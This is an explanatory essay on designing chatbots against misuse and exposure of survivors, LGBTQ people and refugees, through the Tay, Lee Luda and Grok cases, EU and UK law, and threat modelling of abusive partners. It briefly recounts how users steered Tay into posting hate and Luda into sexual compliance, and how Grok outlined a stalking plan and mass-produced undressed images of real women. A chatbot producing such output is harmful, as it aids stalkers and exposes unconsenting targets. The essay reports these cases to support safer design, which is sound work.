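# Designing AI systems to resist misuse and to avoid exposing marginalised people

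## What counts as misuse, and who is harmed by it

Conversational AI systems, or chatbots, answer people in ordinary language, and many can also search an organisation's records, read documents and send messages. Most people use them for harmless things, but some use them to hurt somebody, for example by finding a former partner who has moved away, writing threats, imitating a person the victim trusts, or working out from scattered remarks that a colleague is gay. Designers cannot stop all of this, but they make it easier or harder when they decide what a system stores, what it will look up and for whom, and which requests it declines. The stakes are highest for people who are in danger once someone identifies or finds them, including survivors of domestic abuse, LGBTQ people, refugees and members of persecuted minorities.

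### Misuse, abuse, malfunction and dual use

*Misuse* is the use of a system to cause harm that its designers did not intend. It can happen even when the system works as designed. For example, a seller misuses a writing assistant by having it write five hundred fake reviews.

*Abuse* is misuse aimed at a person. It covers stalking, harassment, extortion and coercive control, which is the domination of a partner through threats, surveillance and isolation. An example is a hotel's booking assistant correctly telling a caller which room a guest is in when the caller is the husband she is hiding from.

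A *malfunction* is a failure of the system to work as built, and does not require anyone to intend harm. For example, a software fault might make a bank's chatbot show one customer another customer's statement. If the customer notices and goes back for more statements, the malfunction has led to misuse. *Dual use* means that one function serves both good and bad ends. People who fear that someone is tracking them may ask, "How can I tell whether this phone is sharing its location?", but so may people who are doing the tracking.

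"Abuse" can also mean cruelty toward the AI system itself. In October 2026, Anthropic, which makes the Claude models, announced a ban on "sustained and needless abusive or cruel behavior" toward them, according to Business Standard's *Can AI 'feel' pain?* (2026). That rule raises a question about the moral status of software, which has no bearing on stalking or outing, where the victims are human.

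*The Malicious Use of Artificial Intelligence* (Brundage, Avin and colleagues, 2018) loosely defines malicious use as any practice intended to compromise the security of individuals, groups or a society. It sorts threats into digital security (automated hacking, or fraudulent messages tailored to each recipient), physical security (attacks with drones) and political security (mass surveillance and propaganda). It leaves out indirect harms such as mass unemployment, and dangers that arise between parties who mean no harm, such as competitors who cut corners on safety. A stalker fits the definition well enough, but the three categories suit criminals, armed groups and governments better than a violent former husband. The report's forecast that AI would let more people carry out attacks, and make more people worth attacking, by doing work that used to take human labour and skill does apply to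 him.

*The Risks of Machine Learning Systems* (Tan, Taeihagh and Baxter, 2022) starts from the designer's intentions instead of the attacker's. It defines "misapplication risk" as the risk that an ideal system poses when someone uses it for a purpose, or in a manner, that its creators did not intend. Because the system is assumed to be ideal, the harm cannot be blamed on a bug. One example is a driver who leaves the driver's seat of a partly self-driving car. The size of the risk depends on whether the maker can prevent, detect and stop such use. The car might slow to a halt when the seat empties, but drivers can bypass that. A company that relies on journalists and whistleblowers for detection will probably miss the vast majority of cases. Detection also helps little if the company cannot then cut off access quickly.

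The driver means no harm, so he has misapplied the car but not misused it in the sense defined above. The three abilities also apply to deliberate harm, but a person who means harm will look for a way around them.

### The parts of a system and the people around it

The *shelter assistant* is a fictional system run by a network of shelters for people who have fled violent homes, young people whose families threw them out for being gay or transgender, and refugees. Clients use a chat on their phones to ask about beds, legal help and safety. Staff use a search tool that answers questions using the case notes of 12,000 clients. The notes hold names, past and present addresses, health problems, migration status and the names of the people a client is afraid of. Caseworkers use these details to help clients, but the same details would also be useful to the person a client ran from.

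Suppose a caseworker asks the assistant, "Which of our clients have a court date on Thursday?" *Account controls* determine who may ask what. Staff log in, each login opens only certain records, and the network can suspend it. An *input filter*, often a smaller program, then checks the message for signs of trouble. The system adds the message to the *instructions*, a standing text in which the network describes the assistant's job and what it should decline.

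Both go to the *trained model*, the part that produces language. It is a very large set of numbers that a developer has adjusted, using an enormous quantity of text, until the model predicts text well. Further training can make it decline certain requests. Training can also have unwanted effects. Tan and colleagues point out that such models sometimes memorise personal information from their training data.

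The model has no information about Thursday's hearings, so it uses a *tool*, in this case a search of the *stored data*, which here means the case notes. Designers can limit the search to the notes this caseworker has a right to see. They can also decide what the notes contain. An *output filter* checks the draft reply before it goes out. A *log* records who asked what and when, so a manager can notice a worker who has looked up the same client forty times.

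Safeguards can sit at any of these points, but some are stronger than others. An instruction to keep addresses secret is weak because the model processes it as more text, and a persistent user may persuade the model to ignore it. Not storing addresses is safer, since the system cannot reveal an address it does not have. Account controls usually act only after someone has tried something, but large companies rely heavily on them. Anthropic banned 11.4 million accounts between January and June 2026. In the same period, it received 398,000 appeals and overturned 42,000 bans, roughly one for every ten appeals. The bans cover all kinds of rule violations, including breaches of rules about which countries Anthropic serves, so readers cannot tell from the total how many bans protected a person.

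The *operator* is the organisation that runs the system and sets its rules, in this case the shelter network. Operators often rent the model from a developer. The *user* is whoever is typing, who might be a client, a caseworker or somebody who has picked up a client's phone. Companies sometimes use these words differently. Anthropic's *Usage Policy*, for example, counts everyone who submits inputs to its products as a "user", including businesses that build on its models and those businesses' customers.

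The *target* is the person whom misuse harms, and she is often not a user. She may never have heard of the assistant, has not agreed to its terms, and cannot change its settings. She will also not be there to report a bad answer, so a company that learns about problems only from its users' complaints will not hear from her.

### Why one leak does different damage to different people

*Historically marginalised* groups are those that laws, police, employers, religious bodies or families have excluded or punished over a long period for who they are. Examples include LGBTQ people and, in many countries, ethnic and religious minorities. The history matters because much of it continues today. A statute may still be in force, the police may still hold a file, or a father may regard his gay son as a disgrace. Survivors of domestic abuse are not quite a group in this sense, but they face a similar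 risk because someone willing to hurt them needs only one piece of information to do so.

*Exposure* means revealing a person's identity, location or sensitive trait to someone who should not have it. A *sensitive trait* is a fact such as sexual orientation, gender history, migration status, health or religion, whose disclosure can bring punishment or violence. Suppose a leaked line of chat contains a first name, a neighbourhood and the words "my girlfriend". For most men, this would be a small embarrassment. If the writer is a woman whose family does not know about her sexuality, the line outs her. *Outing* is the exposure of someone's sexual orientation or gender history without their consent. If the writer has fled a husband, the neighbourhood could help him find her. A bank can replace a leaked card number, but this kind of exposure cannot be undone.

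An assessor who asks how much a leaked message hurts a typical person will underestimate the harm to the people most likely to be seriously hurt. Tan and colleagues write that some social groups may be more vulnerable to a system's effects, and that designers may therefore need lower thresholds for harm for those groups. In the case of the shelter assistant, nearly every client belongs to such a group.

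### Tay

Microsoft put a chatbot called Tay on Twitter on 23 March 2016. The company gave it the persona of a young woman and meant it to entertain Americans aged 18 to 24 and to improve by talking with them. Microsoft had some reason for confidence, since its Chinese chatbot XiaoIce already had about 40 million users. *Learning from Tay's introduction* (2016), the apology Microsoft published two days after the launch, lists the precautions: filters, studies with varied groups of users, and stress tests. According to New America's *The Perfect Tweetstorm*, Tay also had prepared replies for some sensitive subjects, such as the death of Eric Garner after a police officer put him in a chokehold in 2014.

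Within 24 hours a group of users had Tay posting racist, sexist and anti-Semitic messages, and Microsoft took it offline.

Microsoft blamed a "coordinated attack" that exploited a vulnerability, which it did not describe. Walker (2016), in *The Internet Turns a Chatbot Into a Nazi*, identified part of the cause. Anyone could tell Tay to repeat a phrase, and Tay would post it. This function worked as built and involved no learning, although Tay may also have learned some of its hatred from users, as people usually tell the story. The function let strangers publish anything they liked from a Microsoft account, and the posts could insult people who had never interacted with Tay.

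Microsoft wrote that it had stress-tested Tay "specifically to make interacting with Tay a positive experience". Tests with that aim suit users who want a pleasant chat. Microsoft also said it had prepared for many kinds of abuse and had overlooked this one. But Miller, Wolf and Grodzinsky (2017) argued in *Why We Should Have Seen That Coming* that software that changes itself in response to the public always has a weakness of this sort, so its developers should expect trouble even when they cannot predict its form. They thought Microsoft owed the public at least human monitoring for the first 24 hours, and that this would have kept the offensive posts from public view. That would be true only if someone had approved each post before it appeared. Approving every post makes a chatbot slower and duller, but Microsoft could also have launched Tay somewhere quieter than Twitter.

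### Lee Luda

The South Korean case is less clear-cut and more relevant to exposure. On 23 December 2020, Scatter Lab, a start-up in Seoul, released Lee Luda, a Facebook Messenger chatbot with the persona of a 20-year-old female student. It drew more than 750,000 users before the company suspended it on 11 January 2021.

The sexual harassment came first. In *Navigating Gendered Anthropomorphism in AI Ethics*, Oh recounts that a week after the launch, a post about sexualising Luda appeared on a male-dominated forum, and users shared guides to getting the chatbot to go along with sexual commands. This abuse is mostly cruelty to a system, although Oh connects it to the way some Korean online communities treat real women. In The Korea Herald's *CEO says controversial AI chatbot ‘Luda’ will socialize in time* (2021), Scatter Lab's chief executive, Kim Jong-yoon, acknowledges that experience with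 earlier services had made such behaviour quite predictable. The company had blocked certain keywords, but Kim conceded that a keyword filter could not catch everything.

Luda then made hostile remarks about minorities. It called lesbians "disgusting" when asked about them, and The Diplomat's *Chatbot Gone Awry Starts Conversations About AI Ethics in South Korea* (2021) describes similar output about Black people. The Diplomat attributed this to users who had trained Luda to do it, as others had done with Tay. Kim denied that users' conversations fed straight back into the system, and Oh likewise writes that Luda drew on an existing database and did not learn from conversations after its release. If they are right, Luda could produce hostile replies before any trolls used it, and this part of the affair was closer to a malfunction that some users provoked, though the distinction would hardly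 have mattered to a lesbian who read the reply.

Scatter Lab built Luda from private chats that people had uploaded to its other apps. Users of one, Science of Love, uploaded their conversations from KakaoTalk, South Korea's main messaging service, to find out whether the other person had feelings for them. The country's Personal Information Protection Commission ruled on the case on 28 April 2021, and the Future of Privacy Forum's *South Korea* sets out its findings in English. The commission found that Scatter Lab had trained the model on about 9.4 billion messages from 600,000 users without deleting or encrypting names, mobile numbers or addresses. The company had also put 100 million messages by women in their twenties into a database from which Luda selected its replies.

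Luda's replies were sentences that real women had once written to people they knew, so the chatbot could expose private details without anyone breaking into a system. Users reported replies containing names, bank account numbers and addresses, some of which included the flat number. According to Yonhap's *Chatbot Luda controversy leave questions over AI ethics, data collection* (2021), Scatter Lab maintained that its filters had erased real names but had missed some depending on the context.

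The company also leaked data through GitHub, a public site for sharing code. From October 2019 to January 2021, it kept 1,431 KakaoTalk messages there alongside its models. These included 22 first names, 34 place names, the writers' gender, and whether they were writing to a friend or a lover. Sources disagree about how specific the place names were, which matters to anyone in hiding. The Future of Privacy Forum says they excluded districts and neighbourhoods, but Park (2021), in *Case Study of the AI Chatting Service’s Violation of the PIPA*, a Korean lawyer's note on the decision, says they were at the level of districts and neighbourhoods.

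Scatter Lab claimed it had permission because users accepted terms that mentioned "new service development" by logging in. The commission held that nobody could have foreseen a chatbot from those words. Oh adds that only the person who uploaded a chat had agreed to anything. The other person in the chat had no relationship with the company and no way of knowing that her messages were in its database.

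The commission found eight violations and imposed penalties of 103.3 million won, about $92,900. Yonhap's *Developer of AI chatbot service fined for massive personal data breach* (2021) divides this into a surcharge of 55.5 million won and a fine of 47.8 million. (Oh gives 133 million, which does not match the decision.) The total comes to about 172 won, or 15 US cents, for each of the 600,000 users. On 12 June 2025, a Seoul court valued the injury much more highly, awarding the plaintiffs up to 400,000 won each, according to Hogan Lovells' *Class Action Plaintiffs v. Scatter Lab*. The company appealed.

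Scatter Lab brought Luda back in 2022 with a model to detect abusive messages and a system of penalties for users, The Asia Business Daily reported. Those measures act on users' messages and accounts. They would not have stopped the leak from the reply database, because it began in the stored data, and a user might have received somebody's address after typing only a greeting.

Koreans argued at the time over whom to blame. Lee Jae-woong, a former head of the ride-sharing company Socar, held Scatter Lab responsible rather than the users who exploited its chatbot. Namgung Hoon, the head of Kakao Games, said Luda was not at fault for reflecting young people's prejudices, and worried about heavy-handed regulation. Kim's own admission most weakens the company's case, because it is hard to blame users for harassment after saying that one expected it. Such harassment is *foreseeable misuse*, which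 is misuse that a competent designer could have predicted from ordinary human behaviour.

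## Foreseeable misuse and the designer's responsibility

The idea that makers must plan for misuse comes from product safety law. The European Union's Machinery Directive of 2006 required manufacturers to allow for "reasonably foreseeable misuse", meaning use not intended in the instructions but which may result from "readily predictable human behaviour". For example, someone may reach past a guard to clear a jam without switching the machine off. The manufacturer cannot rely on the manual alone, because people in a hurry do this even when they have read it.

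Article 3(13) of the EU's AI Act, which became law in 2024, adapts the phrase "reasonably foreseeable misuse" to software. In the text on the European Commission's *Article 3* page, it means using an AI system in a way that is "not in accordance with its intended ..." but that may result from reasonably foreseeable human behaviour or from interaction with other systems, including other AI systems. This definition is wider than deliberate harm because it covers careless people as well as malicious ones. It is also narrower, because it excludes harmful uses that fit the *intended purpose*, which is whatever the provider, the company that puts the system on the market, has specified in its instructions, advertising and technical documents. The hotel booking assistant that helps a husband find his wife may be doing exactly what its maker advertised, so a lawyer could argue that nobody had misused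 it under the Act.

A designer who did not foresee a misuse can still be at fault if a competent designer would have. Only the kind of misuse has to be foreseeable, not the particular incident. Anyone who has worked with survivors of domestic abuse knows that some men search for the women who left them. A designer can therefore foresee that such a man might ask a chatbot for his former wife's address, even though nobody could predict who will ask or when.

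For now the definition requires little of most companies. The Act uses it mainly for *high-risk* systems, such as those used in employment, education, policing and border control, whose providers will have to evaluate the risks of foreseeable misuse as well as of intended use. Those duties have been postponed by an amending law, which Cooley's *Digital AI Omnibus Delays Key Deadlines, Introduces New Rules* dates to 24 July 2026. According to Danish Standards' *Digital Omnibus for AI approved*, they will apply to standalone systems from 2 December 2027 and to systems embedded in products from 2 August 2028, partly so that companies have technical standards to follow first. An ordinary chatbot is not high-risk by default, and the shelter assistant probably would not be either, unless the shelters used it to decide who gets help.

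Some duties already apply. Since August 2025, developers of the most capable general-purpose models have had to assess and reduce "systemic" risks, which include foreseeable damage to fundamental rights, but only at scale. The Act also limits the inference of some sensitive traits from biometric data. Since 2 December 2026, as AKOS's *Digital Omnibus on Artificial Intelligence* explains, it has banned systems that generate child sexual abuse material or intimate images of people without their explicit consent.

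### The argument for a duty

Whatever the law requires, there is a moral argument that designers owe something to the people whom others hurt with their products. It goes like this:

1. The designer can predict the misuse.
2. The designer can reduce it at acceptable cost.
3. The target has not consented to the risk and cannot protect herself from it.
4. So the designer owes her precautions.

The last step relies on a rule that most people accept in other areas of life, that someone who creates a danger for strangers should take reasonable care to keep it from harming them.

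The first premise is often easy to establish, because abusers mostly use new tools for old purposes. *Invisible No More* (McGlynn, McDermott and colleagues, 2026), a British report on chatbots and violence against women and girls, points out that UNESCO had already described in 2023 how chatbots could produce harassment in bulk and advise stalkers.

In the second premise, "acceptable cost" needs a meaning. The American judge Learned Hand offered one in 1947, in a case about a barge that broke loose from its moorings. On this test a person is careless who omits a precaution when

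$$B < P \times L$$

where $B$ is the burden of the precaution, $P$ the probability of the harm it would prevent, and $L$ the size of the loss. Suppose, with invented figures, that the shelter network is deciding whether a second worker must approve each look-up of a client's current address. The rule would cost £15,000 a year in staff time. It would cut the yearly chance that an address reaches a violent former partner from 5% to 1%, and the network values that harm at £2 million. The rule then prevents an expected loss of 0.04 × £2 million, or £80,000, and is well worth having. An assessor who priced the leak at what it costs a typical person, say £500, would get £20 and throw the rule out.

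A precaution that requires a second worker burdens the designer, but it also burdens a client who needs collecting at two in the morning when no second worker is awake. Teichmann, in *Risk, Reasonableness and Residual Harm under the EU AI Act*, reads the Act as striking a similar balance, in which providers must anticipate foreseeable misuse and apply measures that reflect the state of the art, but in proportion to the risk.

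The third premise holds for most targets because they are not users. A target can take her photographs down and stay off social media, but then she bears the burden of somebody else's product. Rebecca Hitchen of the End Violence Against Women coalition told McGlynn and colleagues that dealing with AI had become an "extension of women's safety work". A target can sue the person who abused her if she can identify him and pay for the case, but she can collect damages only if he has money.

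### Four objections

The oldest objection to holding designers responsible is that a wrongdoer's free choice comes between the designer and the harm. A stalker, for example, chose to stalk and is therefore to blame. McGlynn and colleagues explain that English law generally doesn't hold people liable for merely failing to prevent harm, and that a chatbot company could argue that the user's decision to follow its chatbot's advice broke the chain of causation. But the courts make an exception for people who negligently create a source of danger that others may foreseeably set off. McGlynn and colleagues cite *Haynes v Harwood* (1935), in which horses were left unattended in a busy street and bolted after a boy threw a stone. The court held their owner liable to a policeman who was hurt stopping them. The boy's choice did not excuse the owner, because the risk of boys throwing stones was one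 of the reasons not to leave horses there.

The moral reply is similar. The stalker can be fully responsible for what he did while a company is also responsible for having made it easy.

General-purpose tools raise a different problem, because nobody can list everything people might do with an assistant that answers any question. CEE Legal Matters' *How AI's intended purpose could define companies' EU regulatory burden* sets out a legal argument along these lines, that a general-purpose system has no specific intended use, so most of the responsibility should pass to the *deployer*, the organisation that puts it into use. Regulators might reply that if a provider's usage policy covers a high-risk application, the provider has acknowledged that application as a function of its system.

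Designers cannot have a duty to foresee every abuse, but that objection is weaker against a duty to deal with the few abuses that keep recurring, such as locating a person, impersonating her, or undressing her in a picture. One industry employee told McGlynn and colleagues that there are a vast number of ways to commit gender-based violence with these systems. Companies can test before release for the ones known from the past, the employee said, and need strong monitoring afterwards to deal with the rest. This division seems right to me, and it means that a designer who could not have foreseen an abuse before release may still be at fault for ignoring it once it appears.

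Small developers fairly complain that precautions are expensive. A start-up cannot staff a safety team, and rules written for large companies may leave only large companies in business. Still, many of the best precautions only require leaving something out. The start-up behind Luda, for example, could have kept private messages out of its reply database at no cost. A small developer also owes less under Hand's test, because fewer users mean a smaller chance of harm. But a search tool holding the case notes of 12,000 people in hiding is dangerous even if a small team built it, and a shelter network that cannot afford to protect it should not use it.

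The objection about released weights is the hardest to answer. Some developers publish a model's *weights*, the numbers it consists of, for anyone to download. The developer then cannot monitor how people use the model, suspend users or withdraw it, and others can retrain it until it stops refusing requests. McGlynn and colleagues cite research by the firm Graphika that found more than ten thousand sexualised chatbot characters presented as minors. People had shared the characters as small files and run them on models that no company controlled.

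Developers can only be responsible for what they can control, so with a downloadable model their duty falls almost entirely before release, when they choose the training data, test the model and decide whether to publish it. Nobody can undo a release, so that stage needs more care, but this is not always a reason against publishing. A shelter, for example, could run a downloaded model on its own computers and never send a case note to an outside company.

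### A knife, a tag, an app and an assistant

Makers of kitchen knives can foresee that some buyers will stab people, and the victims have not consented. The argument fails for knives at the second premise, because a knife too blunt to hurt anyone is also too blunt to cut food. The existing precautions fall on shops, which in Britain may not sell knives to children. McGlynn and colleagues expect chatbot companies to compare themselves to knife makers, who owe no duty to the person stabbed. They answer that selling "extra sharp" knives to anonymous buyers on the dark web would be different. A simpler difference is that a knife maker never sees the knife again after selling it, whereas a company that runs a chatbot processes every request and can decline some of them.

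Location tags help people find their keys, but stalkers can also use them to follow a car. A simple precaution is to warn people when a stranger's tag is travelling with them. When Apple launched its AirTag in 2021, iPhones gave this warning, but Android phones did not give it automatically until 2023. In the meantime, women who did not use Apple's products had less protection than its customers. The warning also alerts thieves who steal a tagged bicycle, but few people would think that a good reason to remove it.

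An app sold for undressing people in photographs causes harm when used as its maker intended, so "misuse" is the wrong word. The maker has a duty not to sell it. The new EU ban reflects the same view.

A general assistant can resemble any of these products, depending on the task. It is like the kitchen knife when it explains a court order, and closer to the tag when it is asked to find where a private person now lives. A version that edits any photograph of a real woman on request can do what the undressing app does. A designer therefore has to apply the argument to each function separately, because it makes little sense to ask whether the assistant as a whole is safe enough.

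### The complaint about "user misuse"

McGlynn and colleagues think that the language of misuse lets companies off. They sort abuse by the part the chatbot plays in it:

| Type | What happens | Example |
|---|---|---|
| Chatbot-driven | The chatbot starts the abuse without particular prompting | A companion app sends its user unwanted sexual messages |
| Chatbot-enabled | A user wants to abuse someone, and the chatbot supplies advice, material or encouragement | Stalking, grooming, online harassment |
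| Chatbot-simulated | User and chatbot produce an abusive scene together | Role-play of rape or incest |
| Chatbot-normalising | Replies excuse abuse or make it seem ordinary | The companion app Replika agrees with an insult to women |

The types overlap. Only the second is plainly misuse that harms someone other than the user. In the first, the victim is the user, who is often a man because men are the main users of companion apps.

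The report's main example of the second type is Grok, the chatbot made by Elon Musk's xAI. xAI's rules prohibit stalking and harassment, but its public documents do not describe how the model should recognise requests for help with either. Grok's standing instructions are to "assume good intent" and to decline certain requests only when the bad intent is clear. The company's published safety tests cover weapons, cyberattacks, self-harm and child abuse material, but there is no sign of tests for stalking. Its terms make users responsible for whatever Grok produces. The report concludes that xAI treats a design failure as "user misuse".

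The evidence for this is uneven. Because the researchers used only public documents, they can show that xAI has not published a method for catching such requests, but not that it lacks one. In a test they quote, Grok laid out a plan in stages when someone asked how a rejected former partner would stalk a woman, which suggests that any such method worked badly. They acknowledge that the wider research is thin. Their search found 2,345 studies, of which 12 academic ones were relevant. Five of those had passed peer review, and nine used data from 2023 or earlier.

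Developers also have a better case than the report suggests. A survivor may ask how stalkers operate because she wants to know what to look for, and a chatbot that assumed bad intent would turn her away. Catching abusers means reading people's chats. An industry employee told the researchers that the employee's company treats chats as private and scans them only for child abuse material. The report presents this as a failing, but a woman asking about shelters from a phone her husband sometimes checks might be glad of that privacy. It is also fair to punish the person who misuses a system. An X spokesperson, quoted in TechSpot's *Grok generating thousands of AI undressing deepfakes every hour*, said that anyone prompting Grok for illegal content would face the same consequences as someone who uploads it.

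All this is a reason to be cautious about declining ambiguous questions, but it does little to justify a designer's decision to build a function that edits strangers' photographs and publishes the results.

### Grok's images of real people

In late December 2025, users of X, the social network that xAI owned, began asking Grok's account there to alter photographs of women and children so that they appeared undressed or in bikinis. The account posted the results publicly. Conger, Freedman and Thompson (2026), in the New York Times investigation *Elon Musk’s Grok A.I. Chatbot Made Millions of Sexualized Images*, report that interest surged on 31 December, when Musk shared a Grok picture of himself in a bikini. Grok posted more than 4.4 million images in the nine days from 31 December, up from 311,762 in the previous nine days.

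Two counts estimated how many of the images were sexual. The Times used one model to detect women in 525,000 of the images and another to classify whether each image was sexual, and reporters checked a selection by hand. It estimated that at least 41% of all the posts, or 1.8 million, were probably sexualised images of women. The Center for Countering Digital Hate, a campaign group that Musk had sued in 2023, examined a random sample of 20,000 images. The Decoder's *Elon Musk's AI chatbot Grok flooded X with millions of sexualized images* reports that 12,995 of these, or 65%, were sexualised, which suggests a total of about three million. The sample included 101 sexualised images of children, which suggests more than 23,000 overall.

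The second figure is higher partly because it includes men and children, and it counts swimwear as sexual. Neither method tested whether the person in the picture had agreed, so the count doesn't establish that all three million are "abusive images", as McGlynn and colleagues describe them. Even a small fraction of either total would still be a great many people. For comparison, Conger and colleagues note that Mr. Deepfakes, one of the largest forums for fake sexual videos, held 43,000 videos of 3,800 people at its peak in 2023.

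xAI had ample warning. Sites like that one had existed for years, and the company had itself launched a "Spicy Mode" for sexual content the previous August. The precautions were also cheap enough for X to adopt them within about two weeks. On 8 January it limited image creation on X to paying users, which cut the numbers sharply, and by 15 January, according to Ofcom (2026), the British communications regulator, X said it had stopped the Grok account from being used to create intimate images of people. Grok's own app and website still let users make sexual content in private. As for the targets, one woman wrote under a picture of herself, "I didn't give you my permission", which was about all she could do.

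The surge also weakens the claim that abusers would have made these images without the product. Tools for undressing people in pictures were already available, but the number of images rose fourteenfold when a popular site made the process free, easy and public, and fell when the site made it harder.

On 12 January Ofcom opened a formal investigation into X. Ofcom's *Investigation into X Internet Unlimited Company* (2026) lists X's duties to assess the risks of illegal content and of harm to children, and to protect people from both. According to SCL's *Ofcom launches investigation into X over Grok sexualised imagery* (2026), Ofcom is examining, among other things, whether X updated its risk assessment before making significant changes to the service, which is close to asking whether X tried to foresee the misuse. In September, Ofcom (2026) warned platforms generally that they had only weeks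 left to put measures against illegal intimate images and deepfakes in place. The investigation into X was still open in mid-October.

### Which chatbots British law covers

Ofcom could investigate X because X is a social network, but it could not investigate the standalone Grok service in the same way. The Online Safety Act 2023 applies to services where users share content with each other, to search services, and to services that publish pornography. According to Ofcom's explainer *AI chatbots and online regulation* (December 2025), a chatbot falls outside the Act if it does not let users interact with each other, does not search several websites or databases, and cannot generate pornography.

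The Act can cover only part of a product. McGlynn and colleagues explain that when ChatGPT passes on search engine results, the Act covers those results but not the text that the model composes. The Act probably would not cover the shelter assistant at all, because its clients can message only the chatbot, its staff tool searches a single set of notes, and it does not make pornography. That would leave one of the most dangerous databases in the country outside the Act, although data protection law would still apply.

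The Crime and Policing Act 2026 has since given ministers the power to extend the rules on illegal content to more chatbots. On 8 December, the Department for Digital, Culture, Media and Sport opened a consultation on how to use that power (*Government seeks views to help plug gaps in laws for AI chatbots*, 2026). The consultation covers image, video and audio generators, and tools that act on a user's behalf. Companies within the rules would have to assess and reduce the risk that their service produces illegal content, or face fines of up to £18 million or 10% of worldwide revenue, whichever is greater. The gap remains until the government puts regulations before Parliament, which it plans to do later in 2027, after the consultation closes on 26 January.

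Even then, the rules would cover only illegal content. Telling a man's family that he is gay is not in itself a crime in Britain, and Ofcom's guidance on protecting women and girls is voluntary. McGlynn and colleagues want a new offence of dangerous deployment. A company would commit it by releasing a dangerous chatbot without taking all reasonable steps to prevent harm, even if nobody had been hurt.

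### Liability in the United States

American laws and proposals differ over who could hold a company to account. McGlynn and colleagues note that California already lets users sue the operator of a companion chatbot that has harmed them. A stalker's target, however, is usually not a user. In Congress, a discussion draft of the SAFE AI Act would make developers liable for their models' unintended actions against third parties, according to Transformer's *The strongest AI bills yet* (2026). That could cover stalkers' targets, though a court would have to decide whether an answer that a stalker asked for counts as the model's unintended action. Neither the draft nor its two main rivals have become law.

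The Federal Trade Commission (FTC), which polices unfair and deceptive business practices, is using its existing powers. CBS News reported in October 2026 that the FTC had subpoenaed Anthropic and OpenAI, reportedly for documents on safety incidents, safeguards and privacy policies. Axios reported later that month that the FTC was demanding testimony from Anthropic's executives.

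## Who the attacker is and what access they have

Designers cannot foresee a misuse without some idea of who would commit it. Security engineers record this in a *threat model*, which states who might attack, what they want, what access they have and what needs protecting. The person most likely to hurt a client of the shelter assistant has probably never broken into a computer, but he may have lived with her for years and chosen her phone.

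### Five questions about an attacker

Threat modelling often starts from the defender's side. Galperin, in *Threat modeling for intimate partner abuse*, slides for a course for software developers, asks what you want to protect, from whom, how likely you are to need the protection, how bad a failure would be, and how much trouble you will go to. The last three questions weigh a precaution much as Hand's test does. Answering "from whom" takes five more questions when the thing at risk is a person:

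1. What is the attacker's goal? A thief gives up when a theft costs more than it brings in. Someone who wants control over a former wife may keep trying for years at a loss.
2. What access does the attacker already have? It could be a staff login, a shared phone bill, or nothing but the public website.
3. How much skill does the attacker have?
4. What does the attacker know about the target? Her mother's maiden name opens some accounts, and her sister's address may be enough to find her.
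5. What power does the attacker have over the target? A person who can hit her, evict her or report her to the immigration authorities can make her unlock the phone herself.

Security work usually assumes that the attacker is a skilled stranger who wants money or secrets, starts with no access, knows nothing about his victim, and has no hold over her. Passwords and encryption work well against such an attacker, but they can fail against a violent husband even when they function as designed, because he differs in nearly all these respects.

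Researchers have largely overlooked the domestic abuser. *Privacy threats in intimate relationships* (Levy and Schneier, 2020) cites a review of 40 academic papers on smart home security. The papers covered 29 kinds of attacker and 100 kinds of threat, but almost entirely omitted domestic abusers. *Threat Modeling Intimate Partner Violence* (Slupska and Tanczer, 2021) adds that the only paper to address such abuse explicitly was dismissive of the risk and left it to the people in danger to protect themselves.

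Standard methods look for threats to a system, so they can miss an abuser who uses it as intended, according to *Threat Me Right* (2025). Rosanna Bellini notes that defences against fraud mostly assume the attacker wants money, so they may not work well against one who wants obedience.

### The partner or relative

*A Stalker’s Paradise* (Freed, Palmer and colleagues, 2018) shows that an abusive partner needs little skill to carry out an attack. The researchers held 11 focus groups with 39 survivors at New York City's Family Justice Centers, which provide legal, housing and other help to people who have suffered abuse. They also interviewed 50 caseworkers, social workers, lawyers and police officers, who together had served hundreds of survivors. They sorted the attacks described in about 1,000 pages of transcripts into four groups.

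Some abusers owned the technology. Twenty participants described men who had bought the phone the woman used, and 27 described men who controlled her accounts, often through a family phone plan that showed whom she called. In at least ten cases, a father gave a child a phone, which let him watch the household after the mother had left him.

Other abusers got into their victims' accounts. Twenty-eight participants said victims had shared passwords while the relationship was good. Twenty-six spoke of "hacking", but this usually meant the man guessed his partner's password or answered a security question about her life. The remaining groups were harassment, which 49 participants had come across on social media, and exposure. In one caseworker's example, a man threatens to post his partner's HIV status on Facebook unless she does as he says.

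Participants gave 47 accounts of abusers tracking people through services meant for finding lost phones or keeping children safe. One man tracked a woman's phone to her caseworkers' building and kicked in the front door. Many people worried about spyware, but participants could confirm only three cases.

Freed and colleagues call the typical abuser a "UI-bound (user interface-bound) adversary". He logs in as an ordinary user, by knowing the password or forcing the victim to enter it, and then does only what the screens and buttons allow, without looking for flaws in the software. A designer can therefore list most of what he could do by going through the product's functions.

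The numbers count participants who raised a subject, so they are a poor measure of how common each attack is. All the survivors were women, most had left the relationship, and few of the relationships were same-sex. Lecture slides from Cambridge, *Spy oT*, also raise the questions of whether the interface really restricts abusers or enables them, and what the more skilled ones attempt. But the basic picture of the attacker has lasted, and *Supporting Socially Constrained Private Communications with SecureWhispers* (2025), which presents a messaging system for people monitored in this way, still assumes an attacker with access to shared devices and accounts.

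Chatbots make the interface-only attacker more capable without requiring any skill from him. On an ordinary website he has to know which page to open, and he sees only what that page displays. A chatbot that remembers months of conversation can search and summarise that history for anyone holding the phone who asks, "Where have I been going on Tuesdays?"

Levy and Schneier explain why familiar protections fail inside a family. As a child, Schneier opened a four-digit padlock at home by trying the combinations. Trying all 10,000 at five seconds each takes just under 14 hours, which is too long for a burglar but not for a bored child. People who live together can also read codes off each other's locked screens. In one published case, a woman unlocked her husband's phone by putting his finger on the reader while he slept.

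Motives are also mixed. Parents track teenagers, and adult children put cameras in their mothers' rooms, often out of love. "The line between watching and watching over is a blurry one," they write. A system would be useless to most families if it treated every family member as an attacker. If it trusts whoever pays the bill, though, it will favour the person with the most power.

Slupska and Tanczer analyse a hypothetical front-door lock that people open with a phone, using four questions from the security engineer Adam Shostack: what are you building, what can go wrong, what should you do about it, and did you do a decent job? The lock has "Owner" and "Guest" accounts. An Owner can read the log of who came and went, and can remove other users. With only the app, an abusive Owner could monitor his partner through the log, lock her out of her home, or unlock the door just before she arrives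 so that she doubts her own memory.

They suggest that everyone in the household should have to approve major changes, and that the lock should notify the others whenever someone reads the log. They also want a log that no user can alter, because a survivor may need it to prove that someone broke a court order. They admit that such measures can also help abusers. If every resident must approve a change, for instance, a violent man can veto his own removal. Levy and Schneier report that advocates sometimes advise a victim to leave an abuser's digital access in place, because cutting it off can lead to worse violence.

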